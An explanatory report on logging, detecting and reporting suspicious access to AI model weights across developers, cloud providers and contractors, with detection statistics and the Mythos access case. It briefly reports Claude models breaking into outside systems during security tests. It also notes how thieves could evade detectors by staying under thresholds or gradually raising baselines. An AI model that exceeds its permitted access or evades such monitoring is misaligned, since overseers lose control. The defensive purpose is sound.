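# Detecting and reporting suspicious access to AI model weights across organisations

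## What suspicious access to model weights is, and why one organisation cannot see all of it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without its developer, the company that trained it. Access to the files is suspicious when there is reason to think that the person or program reading, copying or moving them has no right to. For example, an outsider may be using a stolen password, or an employee may be taking a copy to a new job. Suspicious access usually has an innocent explanation, because engineers open and copy weights every working day to test, improve and serve the model. A competent thief will try to make the theft look like this routine work.

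*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly released models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. A developer always has more than one copy, because training spreads many instances of the weights over different chips and leaves behind numerous checkpoints, which are copies saved during or after the run. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even a developer that has wiped every copy could not prove it to anyone else, so there is little reason to rely on a thief's promise to delete stolen weights.

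Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gives an estimate of less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens of output, about 750 words, once the weights exist. Barnett reckons that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A thief also has to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

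Most developers offer their models through an API, a network interface that takes in customers' prompts and returns answers. The developer can log the prompts, refuse some of them and close accounts, but cannot do any of this for a copy running on somebody else's machines. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said in an interview that a thief can also remove the refusals trained into a model with a little further training (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

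A stolen model soon becomes outdated as better ones are developed. Nevo grants that this matters if the worry is which country or company leads, though he thinks a theft could still be worth years of advantage. It matters much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after its developer has built a better one. If misuse is the concern, even an old checkpoint in a rarely used archive should be monitored for as long as its abilities are dangerous.

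### Three acts that go by the name of model theft

People use "model theft" to mean three different things. The first is copying the weights. The second is using a hosted model without permission, for instance through a customer's stolen access key. The intruder gets answers but not the weights, and the developer can cut the intruder off. The third is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which copies abilities without touching the weights. Developers complained of large distillation campaigns in 2025 and 2026.

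What follows is about copying the weights, because only copying involves access to them. The distinction is less clear in the literature. RAND lists distillation as one way of attacking weights, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of the weights by querying the model.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is relevant to weight theft when the same stolen credentials also give access to the stored weights. Someone who has taken over an engineer's account may try the hosted model first, and their unusual queries may be the earliest trace of the intrusion. Distillation is relevant when an unfamiliar model appears and its answers closely resemble those of the developer's model. It may be a stolen copy or a distilled imitation, and only a stolen copy means that someone gained access to the stored weights.

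### The framework that RAND supplied

Much of the common vocabulary for protecting weights comes from the RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

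The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Many of these routes would not show up in the access log of the main weight store, including bribery and theft from a forgotten, less secure second copy. RAND notes that the routes are independent, so strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in another.

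The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should withstand. It also gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures. The table lists each class with the monitoring measures from the matching benchmark. The figures for staff and money are upper bounds, worded as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them.

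| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level | Monitoring that the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | An access log or audit trail |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and real access | SL3 | Continuing manual review, automated anomaly detection, an insider-threat programme |
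| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4 | Comprehensive anomaly detection over logs with hardware protection |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, state resources | SL5 | No new monitoring item; weights outside production sit on a completely isolated network |

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose account somebody else misuses. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. In the interview, Nevo illustrated the risk with a developer that has 50 people who can read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each will not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50,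 or about 64 percent. With ten people it falls to 18 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration, not a measurement, but the risk would remain substantial even if the figure were considerably higher. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some held that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

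The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about those for higher levels, and RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. RAND offered the benchmarks for calibration, explicitly not as a compliance standard, so anyone assessing a company's claim to a given level should ask whether the company means the goal or the list of measures. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework that adopts RAND's security goals and principles but not the benchmarks.

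Later work has mostly accepted these levels and looked for ways to reach the upper ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents its method as a step from SL3 to SL4. The method aims to make covert exfiltration, the moving of weights out of the systems where they belong, take days or years instead of minutes or hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for data centres that run models while protecting the weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants from AI labs, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security, brought together to write a standard for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to algorithmic insights, the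 know-how behind the models, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels. They found this know-how harder to contain than weights because people can pass it on in conversation.

### Who can see what

Weights do not stay in one building under one company's eye. RAND considered five settings in which they need protection, from training to "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. The developer usually rents at least some of its computers from a cloud provider, the company whose machines store or run the weights. Contractors maintain software, and outside testers examine models before release. Each keeps records of its own part. The division varies from contract to contract, but it tends to look like this:

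| Party | What its records show | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which accounts opened which weight files, and whether the work called for it | Contractors' laptops; the cloud provider's staff and underlying machines |
| Cloud provider | Storage, machine activity and network traffic, across many customers | Whether a file holds weights; whether an engineer had a reason to copy it |
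| Contractor | Its own staff, their devices and their log-ins | What its accounts do inside the developer's systems |
| Outside tester | Its use of the accounts or model copies that the developer gave it | Everything else at the developer |
| Government | Intelligence on foreign groups; reports from victims in other industries | A private company's logs, unless the company hands them over or a law compels it to |

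Two well-known intrusions show that evidence of an attack can lie far from its target. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, began with an old flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, intruders hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, because to each of them the update looked like any other from a trusted supplier. The intruders then attacked more than 200 of these organisations and, by one estimate, had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

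The same problem can arise with weights, as in this invented case. An engineer works for a contractor that maintains a developer's training software. On Monday, her laptop installs what seems to be a routine update. The contractor's security tool detects a new background process but closes the ticket because the process has a valid signature. An intruder controls the process and now uses the laptop to act as the engineer. On Wednesday evening, her account reads a model checkpoint at the developer. She has permission to read it, the laptop is hers, and a migration is due that week.

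On Thursday the same account copies about a terabyte into a new storage area in the developer's cloud account, and over the following days the data is slowly transferred to a rented server. To the cloud provider, this looks like an ordinary customer moving its own files. An outside tester finds a dozen queries on its test account from an unfamiliar IP address. The tester changes the key, assuming that a colleague is travelling. A government cyber agency has known for a month, from a break-in at a law firm, that a certain group rents servers in that address range, but it has no reason to suspect that an AI company is involved.

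All five have behaved reasonably. The tester's unknown address, the destination of the cloud traffic and the agency's list all point to the same range of servers. Seeing any two of them together would have justified a telephone call.

### From anomaly to incident, and three ways to pass it on

Security teams distinguish between anomalies, alerts and incidents. An anomaly is activity that departs from a measured baseline, such as an engineer's first evening read of a checkpoint in six months. Most anomalies are harmless. An alert is an anomaly that a detector has flagged for a person to examine. An incident is an event that someone has examined and judged to have broken security, or to have probably done so. In the invented case, the contractor dismissed an alert and the tester noticed an anomaly, but nobody identified an incident. Security teams also use the term indicator for a sign of an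 attack that one organisation can pass to another: a network address, a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or a pattern of behaviour. The address range that the agency already held was an indicator.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three ways an organisation can then act on what it knows. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange goes in several directions, generally happens before anything has gone wrong, and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a one-way, formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Organisations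 usually report because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, and is done mostly by the affected developer's own staff.

The same fact can be used in response, reporting and sharing. If the developer in the invented case had understood on Friday what was happening, it could have responded by closing the engineer's account, reported the incident to a regulator, and shared the server addresses with rival labs. These activities move at different speeds and need different degrees of certainty. A company can warn others about an address while it is still unsure whether anything has been stolen, but a formal report may have to state what happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines will produce unreliable reports if they require a finished analysis.

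It also recommends a narrow threshold for mandatory reports, arguing that broad definitions bury serious cases under trivial ones. Anomalies and near-misses below the threshold would go through voluntary channels, and it argues that using those channels should not itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. The argument about volume is sound but limited, and it comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which runs a voluntary channel and whose members would be bound by the reporting laws. In slides for a workshop two days later, the Forum noted that it has no part in mandatory reporting. Under its scheme, the contractor's closed ticket and the tester's dozen queries would almost certainly fall below the threshold, and they would reach someone able to connect them only if both firms chose to pass them on.

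## Recording access at the developer, the cloud provider and the contractor

A company can only pass on what it has recorded, and many of the records needed to trace a copy of model weights exist only if somebody set up logging in advance. The developer should first find every copy of the weights, then reduce the number of places and people that hold them, and only then log access at each layer. A developer that starts with logging tends to get detailed records of its main weight store but none for stray copies, such as one an engineer left on a test machine.

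### Finding the copies and reducing them

A usable inventory has one entry for each copy of the weights, listing the model and training step, the location, the size, the file hash, the encryption key, the people and programs that may read the copy, the reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it. Teams will forget some copies when asked for a list, so security staff should also search storage listings, disk snapshots, backups, the output folders of old training jobs, the machines that serve customers, and copies held by outside testers.

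File size is a good first filter for finding model weights, because few other files in a company are hundreds of gigabytes. But developers usually split a checkpoint into many smaller files, and engineers often make compressed versions that store each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks a 1-terabyte model to about 250 gigabytes and changes its file hashes. A thief could still run the compressed version, so it needs its own entry.

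Anthropic had a similar problem with its records in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. No weights were involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic had kept but had not known to include. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious.

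Once the inventory exists, the developer can delete copies that nobody needs and move the rest into a few guarded stores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights are well suited to centralised storage on secured servers. Most researchers need only a model's outputs, so an internal service that runs the model can replace their direct access to its files. Those who do need the files can get access for a few hours at a time, with a second person's approval. The approval also leaves a record of why they wanted the weights.

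### Six layers of records

No single log records every step from a person typing a command to a file leaving the data centre. The division of logs below is typical of a developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider.

| Layer | What the record shows | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage reads | Account, file, volume, source address and time of each read or copy | Developer, from the provider's storage service | Later reads from a machine's local disk |
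| Decryption-key use | Which account asked to unlock which key, and when | Whoever runs the key service, either provider or developer | Further reads with a key that a program has already unlocked |
| Identity and sign-in | Person, device, address, sign-in method and session | Developer; also the contractor, if its staff sign in through its own system | An intruder who takes over an open session |
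| Administrator actions on the host | Privileged commands, memory dumps, disk snapshots, changes to logging | Developer for its virtual machines; provider for the hardware underneath | Actions by an administrator who disables the recording first |
| Job scheduling | Who submitted a job, its code and checkpoint, the machines that ran it | Developer | Work outside the scheduler |
| Network egress | Both addresses, volume and time of each connection | Provider at its network's edge; developer at its own gateways | Whether the data was weights |

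The storage layer is a good place to start recording access, but its logs often need switching on. The large cloud providers record administrative changes, such as a change of permissions, by default. They generally record reads of individual files only if the customer asks, and often charge extra for it. Because programs fetch large files in pieces, one download can generate many log entries. At 8 megabytes a piece, a terabyte takes 125,000 requests. Monitoring should therefore track the total volume each account reads per hour rather than individual requests.

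The key service keeps a second record of the same read. Usually, the storage service encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key that stays inside the key service. To read the file, a program must send the key service a request to decrypt the data key, and the key service logs that request. An intruder who copies the encrypted files from disk without making the request can't read them, and deleting lines from the storage log doesn't remove the key service's record. That record shows that an account opened something, but investigators can use it to identify which model's weights were opened only if each model has its own master key.

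The host layer matters because a model usually has to be decrypted in memory before it can run. An administrator who dumps the memory of a machine serving the model can take the weights without accessing the weight store or the key service.

The scheduler's log comes closest to recording why someone accessed the weights, although engineers keep it mainly for planning. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the storage log would have shown a permitted read, but the scheduler's log could have shown that the migration due that week was not running at the time. Egress records, the last in the path, can show that a large volume of data left but not what it contained.

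### Protecting the logs and deciding how long to keep them

An intruder with administrator rights will try to remove the traces. The usual defence is to send every record within seconds to a separate account, whose administrators have no rights over the weights and whose storage refuses changes and deletions until a set date. The developer can also link the records in a hash chain. If rₙ is the nth record and H is a hash function, the chain stores

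hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

so that each value depends on every record before it. Once an hour the developer deposits the latest value with an outside party, such as its auditor. If somebody later alters or removes an earlier record, the recomputed chain will no longer match the deposited value.

The chain protects records only after they enter it, and a compromised machine may send false records or none. Each source should therefore number its records and send a regular signal even when idle, so that a gap raises an alert.

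The default retention periods in cloud services are too short for this work. Amazon's cloud service keeps its built-in history of administrative events for 90 days, and Google's keeps most data-access logs for 30 days unless the customer changes the setting. Either default would have lost the records from the start of the SolarWinds intrusion, which lasted an estimated 14 months. By comparison, the payment-card industry requires 12 months of logs, and a 2021 White House memorandum required US federal agencies to keep most of their logs searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18.

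Those 30 months are a sensible minimum for weights, and there is a case for keeping the storage and key logs as long as the model remains dangerous, because a stolen copy may surface years later. The cost is modest. If each log line is a kilobyte, a full read of a terabyte model generates 125 megabytes of logs, and a thousand such reads a day generate about 46 terabytes a year before compression. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because sign-in records are personal data about employees, and under European law a company needs a reason to keep them.

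### Joining two organisations' logs

Suppose the contractor's security tool recorded a new process on the engineer's laptop, and the developer recorded a session from the contractor's office a little later. An investigator can connect the two records only if the clocks agree and some value appears in both logs.

All parties should set their clocks from a reliable reference, record times in Coordinated Universal Time and note how far each clock may be off. The larger the possible error, the more false matches the investigator has to rule out. If the contractor's staff open 30 sessions a minute with the developer through one shared internet address, and the clocks may differ by two minutes in either direction, the event on the laptop could match any of the 30 × 4 = 120 sessions in that four-minute window. If the clocks agree to within a second, there is about one possible match.

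The same engineer may appear as an employee number at the contractor, an account name at the developer and a temporary session code at the cloud provider. The developer needs a table that links these identifiers and shows when each was in use, because session codes last only hours and companies reassign account names. Each system should also record the session code. Hundreds of people may share an internet address, so both sides of a connection should also record the port number, which distinguishes connections from the same address. For files, the hash and version number are more reliable identifiers than the name.

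Two firms can test their access logging before an incident. A contractor's employee reads a harmless test file at a time the investigators do not know, and staff at both firms try to reconstruct the path of that access from their own logs. Because the employee is cooperating, a failure would mean that the firms could not trace an intruder either.

### What to ask of a cloud provider and a contractor

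Under the usual cloud contract, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers, while the customer secures its own accounts, permissions and data. The provider can still see information such as file sizes, the accounts that call its services, chip load, and the volume and destination of traffic without reading any content. The law limits how far the provider may look into the data itself.

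Confidential computing further limits what the cloud provider can see. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that the provider's administrators cannot read. Before the machine receives any weights, the processor signs a measurement of the software loaded on it. The key service compares this measurement with an approved value and releases the decryption key for the weights only if they match. A provider employee who copies the machine's memory gets encrypted data.

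The provider still sees traffic, timing and volume, but it can no longer inspect the memory for an intruder's tools, so the developer must monitor for them from inside the machine. Confidential computing also does little against an insider who can approve new software, and somebody with physical access to the hardware may be able to defeat it. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked the adoption of confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among the areas where the field still has to make progress.

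A developer should settle the following points before it puts weights on a provider's machines:

- logs of individual file reads, delivered within minutes
- a record, with the reason, of each time the provider's staff or subcontractors enter the developer's machines or storage
- a freeze on deleting relevant records within hours of a request, including network records that the provider normally keeps to itself
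- notice within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, once the provider suspects an intrusion into systems that hold or run the weights
- permission to give the records to investigators, authorities and other affected companies
- a security contact who answers at night

The word "suspects" matters because a provider that only has to report confirmed breaches can wait weeks while it investigates. Some of these items are standard products. Google's Access Transparency logs Google staff's access to customer content, and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse such access. A small developer may have to accept the standard terms.

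Contractors and outside testers need similar terms, together with a ban on shared accounts and a duty to report breaches of their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of its incidents to a misconfiguration inside a third party's evaluation environment. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, had noticed unexpected outbound traffic in these environments before 23 July. He wrote that Anthropic's reply to his first letter had not addressed the question. Although his question was not about weights, a developer would have to answer the same one after a suspected theft, and could do so only with a right to the contractor's network logs.

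### What developers say they do, and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic has published the most explicit standard of the large developers, but has since changed the policy that contained it. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which called for strong protection of weights against most attackers. The measures included minimising and monitoring access to weights, managing logs and setting traps for intruders. The standard did not cover states that target the company specifically, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Excluding these insiders leaves out many of the people whom access logs are meant to monitor. When Anthropic put the standard into effect that month, it also described two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth.

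Anthropic explains that its original policy rested on if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards, for example against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain capability level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, devotes its main chapters to recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The safety levels are now in an appendix of notes. The roadmap and risk reports are therefore the better guide to what Anthropic does now, as the 2025 standard may no longer apply word for word.

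The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The framework sets these goals but does not specify which logs the company keeps.

OpenAI's position was changing in 2026. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the security section for not saying which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand, and suggested principles such as making it hard even for staff to download the weights. It added that OpenAI had previously declined to share information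 about security incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

In August, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and additional monitoring, after it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's work on monitoring and containment as more urgent, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An outsider cannot tell from the phrase "additional monitoring" whether OpenAI logs every read of a checkpoint.

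All of this is what the organisations say they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence behind such statements from 16 companies that had promised the White House, among other things, to protect unreleased weights. For that promise, it scored each company on cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can reach the weights. The average score was 17 percent, which works out at eight of a possible 48 points across the 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

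These figures measure how much companies disclosed, not how secure they are. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and a zero means they found no sufficient document. They acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private, and that the promise was a poor fit for some signatories because they mostly do not develop models. They still argue that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

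An audit would provide better evidence, but common audits may not cover the right systems. Many technology companies have a SOC 2 report, for which an outside accountant tests security controls, often over several months. The company chooses which systems the report covers, and may include the product that handles customers' data but leave out the system that stores the weights. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic planned for outside checks and for sample tests of whether controls worked, with the findings going to management. The 2026 policy provides for external review of risk reports, which is useful but different from testing a log.

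An auditor could run a simple, direct test by picking 60 reads at random from the storage log and tracing each one to a person, a job and an approval. If 5 percent of all reads have no such trail, the sample has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. The auditor could also read a test file without warning and check whether the read appears in the log. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, again as work still to do. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Even so, the gap they describe is visible in the public record, where detailed results of tests on weight-access logs are hard to find.

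### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to eight named companies and about 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. The account came from an unnamed source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

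According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. It located the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Hart's *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (2026) points out that the Mercor breach was public before Mythos was released, so Anthropic could have expected somebody to try this.

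The group was able to use the model by sending prompts and receiving answers. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. None of these accounts describes anyone copying weight files, and Hart contrasts the episode with a "wholesale theft of the model". Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why, if hobbyists got in, one should not assume that foreign intelligence agencies had too. That is a fair question about the hosted model, but the reports contain no evidence that the same route led to the weights.

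Much less is known about the logs. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not say in that statement what its records showed or when it had first looked at them. Fortune (2026) covered the case on 23 April, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. Hart concludes that Anthropic was not watching closely enough, and cites the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who says the company can log and track the use of its models. The conclusion is plausible, since a reporter rather than Anthropic revealed the case, but the public evidence does not rule out that someone at the company had seen an alert and not yet understood it.

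The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to escape detection, so a system that looked for dangerous prompts might have found nothing. Checking the accounts using Mythos against the list of approved users would not have depended on what the group typed, but it would have worked only if each account was tied to one person. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) relays a claim that the group used shared vendor accounts and access keys. If that is right, Anthropic's log may have shown which vendor's access was used but not who used it, and only the vendor's own sign-in records could have identified the person.

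To rule out a theft of weights, investigators would have had to check whether those accounts had permission to read any weight store and then search the storage and key logs for requests from them. Anthropic's statement is consistent with a search that found no such requests, but it does not mention one.

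## Telling suspicious use of an account from ordinary work

A program called a detector does the first sorting of the thousands of daily log entries, to find those that may deserve a closer look. It scores each read, session or day of activity and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

*Chimera* (2025), a system that uses AI agents to simulate insider attacks, calls an outsider who uses an employee's credentials a masquerader and an employee who abuses their own access a traitor. Masqueraders tend to reveal themselves by using the account in ways its owner normally wouldn't, whereas traitors know their own routine, keep to it, and can give a work reason for most of what they do.

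### Five methods and what they miss

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition holds, such as an account copying weights to an unapproved storage area or reading them with no matching job in the scheduler. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes one such rule at Google. If an account signed in from one place while the same employee's badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Rules work immediately, and the analyst can see why an alert fired. However, they miss behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule for, and a thief who learns the threshold can stay under it. For example, a limit of 100 gigabytes a day per account still lets someone copy a 1-terabyte model in ten days.

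A baseline for each account replaces the fixed limit with the account's own history. In the simplest version, the detector takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the account's daily reading over the past month and scores today's volume x as

z = (x − μ) / σ

If an engineer reads 200 gigabytes of weights on an average day, with a standard deviation of 150, a day on which the account reads a terabyte is 5.3 standard deviations above average. A common threshold is 3. Comparing an account with its own history works well against someone using another person's account, but a new account has no history, and a patient thief can gradually raise the baseline. An account whose reading grows by 5 percent a day more than quadruples its volume in a month, yet each day's total stays only about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the previous 30 days. Comparing the account with its level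 six months ago as well as last month catches most of these gradual increases.

Comparing an account with those of colleagues who do similar work also helps. A team's baseline can stand in for a new account's missing history, and an account whose use has gradually risen will stand out from others whose use has not. The comparison also prevents a burst of false alerts in the week before a release, when the whole team reads more than usual. It is usually better to group accounts by the projects and files they use than by job title, because two research engineers may work on unrelated models. If only three people do a job, there is no meaningful average to compare against, and the staff with the widest access to weights often work in groups that small.

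A sequence model learns which actions usually follow which, much as a language model does with words, and estimates the probability p of each new action given the ones before it. The detector adds up the surprise, −log p, over a session. With logarithms to base 10, an action that follows one time in ten scores 1, and an action that follows one time in 10,000 scores 4. An engineer might often open checkpoints, compress files and create storage areas, but rarely do all three in a row. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains such a model on normal behaviour alone, so it needs no examples of theft. However, a new tool or project also raises the score, and an alert for an "unlikely sequence" gives an analyst little to start from.

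A decoy is a file that looks like a checkpoint but that no job uses, so nobody doing ordinary work has a reason to open it. Decoys need no statistics about normal behaviour, and they catch people who are searching. If a store holds 95 real checkpoints and 5 decoys, an intruder who opens ten files at random has a 42 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. An insider who knows which file to take has almost no chance of touching one. False alerts are rare, but backup programs and search indexers can cause them because they read every file. Security staff can exempt those programs by name, and should tell as few people as possible which files are decoys.

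In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, a rule about unapproved destinations would have triggered an alert on Thursday, when her account copied a terabyte into a new storage area. Wednesday evening's read would have looked slightly odd compared with her usual activity. Comparing it with her colleagues' activity might have made it seem normal, because others were preparing for the same migration. A decoy would have helped only if the intruder had searched for the checkpoint instead of opening it directly.

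### Staff who move checkpoints for a living

All of these methods are weakest for the people whose work most resembles theft. A research engineer may copy several checkpoints in a day to compare them, compress one to fit on fewer chips, create a storage area for the results and start the next run at two in the morning. If this engineer reads 3 terabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4, stealing an extra terabyte raises the day's score by only 0.25. Few colleagues do the same work, so there are few people to compare the engineer with. Experiments are also new by definition, so a sequence model will assign low probability to much of the engineer's ordinary activity.

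Changing how engineers handle weights is easier than building a detector that can tell their ordinary work from suspicious use. The internal service that runs models for researchers could also copy a named checkpoint between approved stores, so engineers would not have to read the file themselves. Direct reads by people would then be rare enough for an analyst to review each one.

For the reads that remain, the engineer's request for approval can state which checkpoint is going where, and when. The detector then compares what happened with the request, so it doesn't need to estimate what is normal for that person. This catches a masquerader who does not know about the request, and a traitor who takes more than they asked for. It doesn't catch a traitor whose request is a pretext, unless the approver recognises it as one. Researchers will object to the delay, and if the service is slow they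 will keep private copies to avoid using it.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when thefts are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts can reach the weights, each makes 50 accesses a day, and one access in 100 days is malicious. That is one in 5 million. The detector catches 95 percent of malicious accesses, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 0.1 percent. It raises about 50 false alerts a day. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, follows from Bayes' rule:

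precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and π the share of cases that are malicious. The result is that about 0.02 percent of alerts are real, or roughly one in 5,300. If each alert takes 15 minutes to examine, the team spends 12.5 hours a day on them. An analyst who has closed thousands of harmless tickets may well close the real one too.

The company can instead score each account once a day, which reduces 5 million decisions to 100,000. At the same two rates, this yields about one false alert a day and a precision near 1 percent. This improvement depends on the detector keeping its false-positive rate at 0.1 percent when it scores whole days. Grouping the old alerts by account would not achieve that rate. An account that makes 50 accesses, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alert, has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one, so about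 49 accounts a day would still trigger false alerts.

A signal from another organisation improves the figures much more. Suppose the cloud provider's own detector fires on 80 percent of malicious account-days and 1 percent of harmless ones, and the company acts only when both detectors fire.

| What the company scores | Harmless cases in 100 days | False alerts in 100 days | Chance of flagging the theft | Precision |
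|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each access | 5 million | 5,000 | 95% | 0.02% |
| Each account-day | 100,000 | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Each account-day, with both detectors firing | 100,000 | 1 | 76% | 43% |

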